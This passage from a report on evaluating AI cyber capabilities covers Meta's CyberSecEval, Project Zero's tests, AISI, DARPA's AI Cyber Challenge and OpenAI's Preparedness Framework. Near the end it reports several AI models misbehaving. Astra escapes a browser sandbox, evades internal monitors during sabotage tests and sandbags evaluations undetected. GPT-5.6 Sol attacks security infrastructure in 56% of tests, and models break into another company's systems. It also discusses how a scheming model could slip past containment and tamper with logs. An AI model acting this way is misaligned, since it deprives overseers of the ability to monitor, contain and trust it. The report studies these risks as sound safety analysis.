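They found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to take in at once. It was poor at building exploits for them. It wrote realistic phishing emails when an expert supplied background on the target, but it was unreliable at listing targets. OpenAI concluded that the model did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploitation or navigating a network.

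These findings were probably accurate, but OpenAI published them without a task count or a score, so nobody could repeat the same probing on a later model and measure how much it had improved. OpenAI called the exercise useful but not comprehensive, and acknowledged that its choice of experts had introduced biases.

### Meta's three test suites

Meta's first suite mostly measured things other than skill, such as whether models would agree to help with cyberattacks. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, sent seven models 1,000 requests for such help across ten categories of attack method. Another model judged whether each answer would help an attacker. On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests.

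That figure measures how willing the models were to help, so a model highly skilled at hacking would have looked safe if it refused every request. The judge caught only 84% of the harmful answers, and 6% of the answers it flagged were harmless. The rest of the suite tested whether models wrote insecure code, which is mainly a risk to the models' users.

In April 2024 Meta added a test of whether models could exploit software flaws. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) randomly generated programs, each about 100 lines long and containing a flaw, and asked the model for an input that would exploit it. Because the programs were new, models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Most models failed to solve the tasks completely, although those better at programming scored higher. The best score on the buffer-overflow tasks, where too long an input overwrites neighbouring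 memory, was 0.05 out of 1.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for vulnerabilities at Google's Project Zero, improved on that score two months later, in June, when they repeated two parts of the test under conditions closer to those of their own work. Meta had shown the model the whole program and required it to answer without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. They also allowed up to 20 separate attempts, each of up to 16 steps, and used software to check whether any had worked.

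The table gives their scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The scores for memory corruption, a broader group of flaws in how programs handle memory, come from a version of the test that detects crashes more reliably.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning and tools, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
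| Reasoning and tools, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The model was the same throughout. On the buffer overflow tests, reasoning and tools accounted for most of the improvement. On the memory corruption tests, they barely raised the score in a single attempt, but more than doubled it when combined with repeated attempts.

Small changes to the prompt and tasks also affected scores. Adding one sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised the buffer overflow score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The researchers also noticed that some memory-corruption tasks had an unintended solution much easier than the intended one. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score dropped from 0.76 to 0.55.

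Even after these gains, Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Researchers spend much of their time working out where to look, which these tasks don't require.

Meta's third suite, released in July 2024, included one of the few controlled studies of uplift. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each had an hour to attack a practice system without an AI model, then an hour to attack a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases.

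Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack. The study could have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't rule out a modest one. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may explain some of the novices' improvement.

Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 models attack a Windows server on their own. In 85 runs, the models were good at finding the services running on the server, but every attempt to use an exploit failed. The researchers hadn't tried more advanced prompting or more elaborate agents, which had made a large difference in Project Zero's experiment a month earlier. They could easily repeat this test with better tools, but would have needed many more volunteers to get a clearer answer about uplift.

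### Harder tasks from AISI and outside firms

In 2023, AISI also started by questioning models in a chat. It then moved to CTFs and later to cyber ranges, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It graded its CTFs at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. In a later analysis, the AI Security Institute reported success rates near 100% for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its suite, which went up to 12 hours. With success rates that high, the suite could no longer show where those models would start to fail.

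Academic researchers also built test suites. Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing on *Cybench* (2024), in which a model may have to identify the file that contains a vulnerability and then the faulty code. Public suites are convenient because anyone can use them, but their solutions may appear in a model's training data.

Specialist firms keep private tasks for this reason. Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs until 2025, works with major developers on their evaluations and has a library of unpublished challenges. Its own scheme of cyber skills leaves out general programming and planning because they aren't specific to hacking, though Irregular says that poor planning commonly holds models back. A firm that depends on developers for business isn't a fully independent judge of their models, but it can offer expertise and secrecy that a public benchmark can't.

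Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the firm's testing system unexpectedly found three zero-days during private evaluations of models on realistic software. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one was in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. Irregular told the maintainers and worked with them on fixes. Earlier cyber tests had been safe to run because the flaws were artificial, but a test on real software can produce information that a criminal could use.

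### What each stage of an attack costs

A CTF score doesn't show how much easier a model would make a real attack. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to connect the two with a framework based on attackers' costs. They compare their method to the way economists measure inflation. The method takes a "basket" of typical attacks and tracks how far AI reduces the cost of each.

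Drawing on the misuse attempts they had analysed and on records of other attacks, they chose seven types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept other people's communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
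- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

The researchers selected 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds, to find out which stages take attackers the most time and money. Ten offensive security experts at Google each studied two attacks. For every stage, they estimated how many days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Colleagues then commented on the estimates.

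The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
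| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Preparation therefore took more than half the cost on average, which supports the researchers' complaint that evaluators had focused too much on exploitation. However, some exploit writing probably falls under weaponization, so the table doesn't show that exploits are cheap. The estimates are also rough, and single cases can shift them substantially. Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives drops from 18% to 11%.

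For the tests themselves, the researchers took 50 challenges from Irregular's unpublished library. Some tasks required the model to hide from security software or attack a simulated network. Gemini 2.0 Flash could issue up to 30 commands in each challenge, and it solved 11 of the 50:

- both of the trivial ones, which only checked that it could follow instructions
- four of the eight easy ones
- four of the 28 medium ones
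- one of the 12 hard ones.

The model's success rate was 40% on staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made simple mistakes in its commands or kept trying small variations on an approach that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at staying hidden because those tasks depended less on long sequences of exact commands. The higher score may therefore reflect the type of task as much as the danger the model poses.

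*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) concluded that models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough abilities. That seems a fair reading of a score of 11 out of 50. But the framework only partly met its goal, because the published results included success rates and a chart of where AI might reduce costs, but no estimate of how much money an attacker would save.

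Three months later, Google reported a significant increase in cyber uplift with its newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the company's threshold, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but Google started testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Repeated tests had given the company some warning before a model reached the threshold.

### Arguing from a score to acceptable risk

A low score doesn't by itself show that a model is safe to release. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, set out the further steps needed to show this in a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases.

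This template argues from inability: the model can't do enough harm to matter, even with no safeguards. The researchers chose cyber partly because its near-term risks were relatively well established. Their main example has four steps:

1. **Objective.** The developer claims that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Risk models.** The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could help to cause serious harm. In the example, a technical non-expert uses it to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
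3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses CTFs that require similar skills. Ideally, it also tests people on them to learn what score separates a non-expert from a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. **Evaluation.** The developer shows that the model can't raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level, and that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

A model that can't solve a beginner's task is unlikely to help anyone break into a power station. Developers need harder tests for models that can solve it, because those models might still be useless for such an attack.

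Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail. Developers may be tempted to choose tasks that their model does badly. Some attack methods are secret, so the list of risks may be incomplete. A state might have private data on vulnerabilities that would make the model much better at hacking than it was in the test. A model might also underperform on purpose, though the researchers thought this very unlikely with the models of 2024.

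The researchers suggest outside review and cautious thresholds as partial remedies. No test can cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so developers would have to watch for those after release. The researchers also don't set a number for "unacceptable" risk, because they think nobody can yet calculate such risks reliably. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, add that capability tests don't measure whether attackers would adopt a model or how much damage they could do with it.

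Developers also can't argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous once it becomes capable enough. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in 2026, it had to argue instead that its safeguards would hold, which is harder to show with a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise.

### How attempts and budgets change a score

The last step of the safety case depends on how much the evaluators let the model do. For example, if a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

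If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, an evaluator who averages the attempts will report 30%, while one who allows ten attempts and counts any success will very probably record the task as solved. In general, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving the task at least once in k independent attempts. Even with a 5% success rate, it has about a 40% chance of solving the task in ten attempts.

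This formula works for a single task but not for the average score across a suite. In Project Zero's experiment, GPT-4 Turbo with tools scored 0.36 on memory corruption in a single attempt. If it had had a 36% chance on every task, ten attempts would have raised its score to about 0.99. The actual score was 0.69, because its chance of success varied widely between tasks and was small on the hardest.

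The higher figure is more relevant to defenders when a criminal can retry cheaply and unnoticed, and the single-attempt figure is more relevant when the first failure sets off an alarm. Some researchers use a rule between the two. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky successes.

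Evaluators also limit the length of each attempt, often in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For around 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

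Older models gained less from long attempts because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. From November 2025, the newest models could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A difference that large could change whether a developer thinks its model has crossed a threshold.

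McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models' results on 71 of AISI's CTFs, with five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' scores were still rising at the token limit. The researchers recommend publishing scores at a range of token budgets and comparing models at the same budget, because a small fixed budget can hide much of newer models' progress. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found no sign of a plateau on cyber ranges as token budgets grew.

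Early tests may have made models look weaker than they were. Meta allowed a single answer with no reasoning, and Google DeepMind stopped Gemini 2.0 Flash after 30 commands. These limits were reasonable for comparing models, but developers couldn't safely assume that an attacker could achieve no more than the tests showed.

Longer tests were still affordable. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a task that a model solves 30% of the time costs about $33 per success, which would deter very few criminals. At the same price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Developers could repeat that for every new release far more easily than they could organise another 62-person trial.

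## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

While developers and institutes tested whether models could break into practice systems, DARPA ran a larger trial of whether AI could find and fix flaws in real software. It announced the AI Cyber Challenge on 9 August 2023, the same week as the chatbot contest at DEF CON. As in DARPA's 2016 contest between machines, people could not help the systems during the competition, but entrants could now use language models.

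DARPA (2023) wanted tools to protect open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers write much of it, and it is part of roughly 80% of modern software systems, including those in cars, factories and power grids. A flaw in a popular program can therefore expose many organisations.

The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) put the prize money at $18.5 million. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) added that DARPA would offer $7 million to small businesses that wanted to compete. The announcement linked the contest to the AI companies' voluntary commitments and to the executive order that officials were then drafting.

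Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each eventually gave $350,000 in credits for their models, along with technical support. Microsoft gave Azure cloud credits and lent experts. According to Google (2024), its staff also helped design the tasks and tested them with their own system.

### From source code to a tested patch

Each entry was a "cyber reasoning system", a set of programs that ran unattended on cloud computers and called on language models when needed. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared the code of all seven finalists. Several of these researchers had competed, and others had helped to organise the contest. Most of the systems worked roughly like this:

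1. **Analyse the code.** The system builds the program and maps how its parts connect.
2. **Find a candidate flaw.** Language models and older code scanners pick out suspicious places.
3. **Prove it.** The system produces an input that reliably makes the program crash or misbehave. For a PDF reader, this might be a PDF file that crashes it.
4. **Write a patch.** A language model reads the crash report and the surrounding code, works out the cause and proposes a change.
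5. **Check the patch.** The system rebuilds the program, confirms that the input no longer causes trouble and runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works. If not, it goes back to step 4.

A fuzzer can skip the second step. Its altered inputs crash the program first, and the system works out the cause afterwards.

Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. In the final, systems also had to judge whether each of 13 alerts from a code scanner was genuine, and five were false.

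### How the final was scored

A proof earned up to two points, a patch up to six and a correct verdict on an alert up to one. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through earned 4.5 points. A team could earn up to seven more points by linking the proof, patch and alert for the same flaw, but a wrong link lowered its score.

The organisers then multiplied the team's score for each task by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while teams that were right 50% and 40% of the time lost about 6% and 13%. This left room for experiment but discouraged mass guessing, which in real life would overwhelm a project's maintainers with bad reports.

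Every patch also had to withstand all the other teams' proofs. A patch was worth three times as many points as a proof, and teams did not need to write a working exploit, whereas in 2016 systems had earned points by breaking into rivals' software.

### The semifinal and the final

DARPA held the semifinal at DEF CON in August 2024. Nearly 40 systems searched for vulnerabilities in altered versions of five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Tika. According to DARPA (2024), seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final. To accept the money, they had to agree to release their systems as open source.

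The 2025 final ran for about 143 hours and had 53 tasks. The software included curl, which transfers data over the internet, Wireshark, which inspects network traffic, and several healthcare programs.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found, as first announced | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

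Reports of the final differ because Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which DARPA later corrected to 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also says in one place that teams patched 68% of the flaws they had identified. They patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found.

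Better AI explains only part of the improvement. The teams had had another year to work on their systems, and the tasks and rules had changed. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved to exist, which held back systems that were better at repair than at discovery.

DARPA's average cost of $152 per task understates the cost of patching a flaw. Carney's slides show that it was the average cost per success, and a success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a set of links. The seven teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,350 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure overstates the cost of patching a flaw, because the teams were duplicating one another's work.

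Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million with 393 points. Trail of Bits, a security firm that had worked with Britain's AI taskforce, won $3 million with 219 points. Theori won $1.5 million with 211 points, and would have come second without its inaccurate submissions.

Much of Team Atlanta's lead came from keeping its system running. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped working partway through, and another team's system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

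### What the language models added

To separate the models' contribution from that of older tools, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the final's tasks, for up to six hours at a time. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any language model. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs.

The contestants found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Some were reachable only through a correctly structured file, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which random changes are very unlikely to produce. Others required input that was compressed or text-encoded. A language model can read the code, work out what input the program expects and write a short script to generate it. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the models, because few teams had made other major improvements to their fuzzers. One team that used only basic fuzzing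 and language models still found several flaws that the fuzzer alone had missed.

This comparison favoured the fuzzer, because the researchers directed it only at the parts of each program that contained flaws. The organisers had also made many of the C flaws easy to find, because they wanted to test patching. But older tools still mattered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug searched mainly by fuzzing, with models in a supporting role, and had the second-highest score for proofs. Only $82,000 of the teams' total spending went on language models.

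The models were more important for patching but less reliable at it. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proof of each planted flaw. Between them, the agents correctly patched 36 flaws. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, all of which had passed the automatic checks. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

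The one real flaw found in the semifinal, in SQLite, shows why it is difficult to judge whether a patch is correct. According to Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, a proper fix has to check that certain arguments, which come in pairs, are even in number. A patch can prevent the crash without making this check. The final also relied on tests to check patches, so some of its 43 successes may have been wrong.

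Newer models still produce incomplete patches. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Both models rarely produced a complete fix.

### The systems after the contest

All seven teams released their code, but for months hardly anyone else could use it. According to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the systems had been built for a cloud environment that closed after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines there. Chin and colleagues, some of whom were on Team Atlanta, built a framework that let the system run on local machines, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

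By April 2026, Team Atlanta had used the framework to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, would host the framework. The team behind another finalist, FuzzingBrain, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36 by the time Woeste published *Hack to the Future*.

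Engineers hired to check the real flaws from the final reproduced 27 issues, more than DARPA had first announced, but some were not security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, warn users to expect errors when it processes documents, so an input that caused one did not count as a security flaw. The checking spared maintainers the work of sorting through unconfirmed reports, which had become a serious burden elsewhere. The curl project ended its bug bounty after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

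Several members of Team Atlanta took what they had learned to Microsoft. Their new system helped find 16 Windows vulnerabilities that the company announced on one day, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a later trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

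### Where defence and attack part

An attacker looking for a way into open-source software has to understand the code, find a likely flaw and produce an input that triggers it. DARPA's contestants began with the same three steps, so the defensive contest also measured how well AI systems could do much of an attacker's research.

Once the program has crashed, a defender has to remove the cause without breaking anything else, while an attacker has to turn the crash into something useful, such as running their own code, and often has to get past protections in the operating system. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, distinguishes showing that a vulnerability exists from showing that someone can use it to take control of the program.

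Team Atlanta found a null-pointer flaw in SQLite, a kind that usually only crashes a program. Soon afterwards Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found a memory flaw in SQLite that an attacker could have exploited. Proof of either flaw would have counted under DARPA's rules, despite the difference in severity. Many of the real Java flaws found in the final only made a program run out of memory or stack space, which might take a service offline but would rarely give an attacker access.

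The 54 proofs therefore don't amount to 54 ways to break into a computer. But the contestants had no reason to turn them into working attacks, so the results don't show how many of the flaws they could have exploited.

Examining code changes for flaws is a defensive skill especially close to an attacker's. Fifteen of the 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed were in tasks where the system had to examine a recent change to the code. An attacker can similarly study a software maker's patch to find the flaw it fixes, as in the automated attack that Google reported in the autumn of 2026.

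Defenders now have reasons to build exploits too. Kim wants to generate them automatically, to judge how serious a flaw is and to test whether a patch stops an attack. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that finds, exploits and patches flaws. In one run, reported in November 2026, the system validated 948 Linux vulnerabilities that would let a user gain higher privileges, and generated patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million.

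The contest also added to the evidence that results depend on the system built around a model. Trail of Bits came second with a system that avoided the most expensive reasoning models and broke the work into small tasks for cheaper models.

### The contest and developers' frameworks

The companies' voluntary commitments and OpenAI's first framework both listed cyber as a dangerous capability in 2023, before any team had competed in DARPA's contest, so the contest was not why developers began to include it. When OpenAI kept cyber on its list in April 2025, only the semifinal results were available. Teams had found 22 of 59 flaws in that round, which gave little cause for alarm.

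The contest had a clearer influence on research. Google Project Zero (2024) says Team Atlanta's discovery inspired it to try Big Sleep on SQLite. Later in 2025, Anthropic listed the contest first among the signs that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. Anthropic's framework already covered cyberattacks by then, so the final gave the company outside evidence about a risk it was measuring.

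## Why cyber stayed on the lists when OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the safety framework it had used since December 2023. It kept cybersecurity as a "tracked category", a risk area in which it tests each major new model and sets capability thresholds, but removed persuasion from the list.

| Tracked in December 2023 | What OpenAI did with it in April 2025 |
|---|---|
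| Cybersecurity | Kept it |
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats | Kept biological and chemical; moved nuclear and radiological to a new list of "research categories" |
| Persuasion | Removed it |
| Model autonomy | Kept self-improvement; moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research categories |

Research categories are dangers that OpenAI wants to understand better before it sets thresholds for them. OpenAI didn't make persuasion a research category either, but it kept parts of it elsewhere. The 2023 persuasion category had included tests of deception and social engineering. In the new framework, OpenAI put social engineering under long-range autonomy, and deception of a model's overseers under a research category called "Undermining Safeguards". The part it dropped was mainly the risk that a model might change the public's beliefs.

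OpenAI had treated persuasion as a serious risk in 2023. Under its first framework, a model would reach High if the content it wrote was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI called a Critical model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". When it released o1 in 2024, OpenAI rated the model a higher risk for persuasion (Medium) than for cybersecurity (Low).

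### Cyber's two thresholds

The first framework had four levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. The second has two levels, and OpenAI can release a model at either if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, either by automating whole attacks or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

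The 2023 version of the Critical level required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", a standard that probably no model could ever have met. OpenAI changed "all" to "many", which made the level reachable, and GPT-6 Astra reached it 17 months later.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on a forum in 2025, points out a different weakness in the definition of High, which depends on automation. OpenAI might still rate a model below High if it made human hackers far more productive without automating their work.

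### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It drew four of these criteria from the framework Meta published in February 2025 and added "measurable".

OpenAI defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set this threshold high deliberately and leaves smaller harms to its other safety policies.

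OpenAI gave three reasons for removing persuasion. It said the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It also said many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made content. Finally, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes other ways the company deals with persuasion, including restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations. OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion had failed, so outsiders have to infer that from the definitions.

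OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can describe how frontier AI would lead to severe harm. For cyber, a lone attacker might use a model to break into military or industrial systems. The 2023 framework also described a path for persuasion, in which a model produces highly persuasive material at almost no cost and sways an election. It is less clear how a swayed election would then kill thousands of people. But OpenAI accepted an equally indirect path for AI self-improvement, which it kept on its list because faster progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences".

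To be measurable, a risk needs tests whose results closely track the potential for severe harm. Cyber has plenty of tests that quickly show progress. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. But capturing a flag is only loosely connected to causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Researchers can measure persuasion by surveying people's opinions before and after they talk to a model, but a changed answer is even more loosely connected to a national disaster.

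What OpenAI did with nuclear weapons shows that measurability mattered. Nobody doubts that a nuclear attack would be severe. OpenAI still stopped tracking the risk, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the company can't fully study it. (It also noted that would-be bomb-makers have trouble getting fissile material.)

Persuasion does worst on severity. A stolen election or a public that no longer trusts anything has no death toll and no obvious financial cost, so OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes it, however bad it is. Propaganda that started a war would count, but OpenAI doesn't discuss that case. Cyber does better on severity, but it doesn't pass easily. At the High level, OpenAI describes only a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, which might shift the balance in attackers' favour. It mentions catastrophe only at the Critical level, and some critics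 doubt that cyberattacks would cause one even then.

The "net new" criterion hardly separates cyber from persuasion. An outcome is net new if nobody could have achieved it with the tools of 2021, and OpenAI counts differences in scale, cost and the type of attacker as new. Cheap, automated hacking therefore qualifies, and so does the cheap, automated persuasion that OpenAI had described in 2023.

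The last criterion is that people would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid meets this criterion because people notice it immediately. Ordinary influence operations probably don't, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. The criterion is a weaker reason to exclude the extremely persuasive model OpenAI had imagined in 2023, because voters can't easily rerun an election and people who have been thoroughly convinced of something don't want to be talked out of it.

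Severity was probably the deciding criterion. If OpenAI had thought persuasion was dangerous enough but too hard to measure, it could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons. Instead, it left persuasion off both lists. Ease of measurement therefore only partly explains why OpenAI kept cyber and dropped persuasion.

OpenAI kept cyber as a category in April 2025 because of what it expected later models to do. It said at the time that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026.

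### Hacking as a threat to the other safeguards

OpenAI gave another reason for tracking cyber that it did not give for persuasion. Developers run and test models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, and use software to monitor what the models do. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might get past both. The company could then lose its ability "to track and mitigate all other risks".

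Hacking skill might let a model leave its sandbox, which knowledge of biological viruses can't do, and the model might also tamper with the logs that would have revealed its escape. OpenAI could then no longer trust its tests for biological weapons or anything else.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High for biology needs protection against theft and against malicious users, while one rated High for self-improvement needs protection only against theft. A model rated High for cyber needs protection against both theft and malicious users. Before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, the chance that the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

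OpenAI can meet this last requirement by arguing that the model cannot act alone, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would catch any misbehaviour, or that the system gives it no means of doing harm. According to the forum analysis, this is inadequate because a model scheming against its developer might misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it, which makes good behaviour in tests weak evidence of good values. Cyber was also the only category that clearly triggered these safeguards, according to the analysis, and even this was slightly uncertain because OpenAI may have meant them to apply only to models that can also act alone for long periods.

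Later evidence made the argument much stronger. In an authorised OpenAI test in 2026, the model Astra built an attack that broke out of a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath, a skill OpenAI had warned about in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, and it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection.

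A model that can escape won't necessarily try to. To test whether models would try, OpenAI gave them very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that they could attack instead of solving the task. The preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked these targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards. OpenAI reported that September that Astra, which was better at hacking, never did. But OpenAI had good reason to worry, because its models had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test in July.

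Containment also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models.

The containment argument's influence on the April 2025 decision is less clear. The 2023 framework had already named OpenAI's own infrastructure as a possible target of a Critical model. But in both versions of the framework, OpenAI put attacks on the outside world first, and by OpenAI's reasoning those attacks alone would have kept cyber on the list.

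The argument also partly applies to persuasion. A model that could convince almost anyone of anything might talk an employee into opening its sandbox instead of hacking its way out. In 2023 OpenAI listed "extracting secrets" among the uses of a model with Critical persuasion ability. The research category on undermining safeguards covers some of this danger, but it has no thresholds.

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, still using the 2025 definition. Eleven days later OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Cyber was a main reason for the revision. OpenAI cited the July break-in and Astra's hacking ability, along with rapid progress in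 its internal research.

### What other developers did

OpenAI was unusual in tracking persuasion at all. The table compares how the main American developers first treated cyber in their frameworks with how they treated it later. For members of the Frontier Model Forum, the third column uses the wording the Forum collected in January 2026. xAI was not a member, so its entry comes from its August 2025 framework.

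| Developer | First treatment of cyber | Later treatment | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
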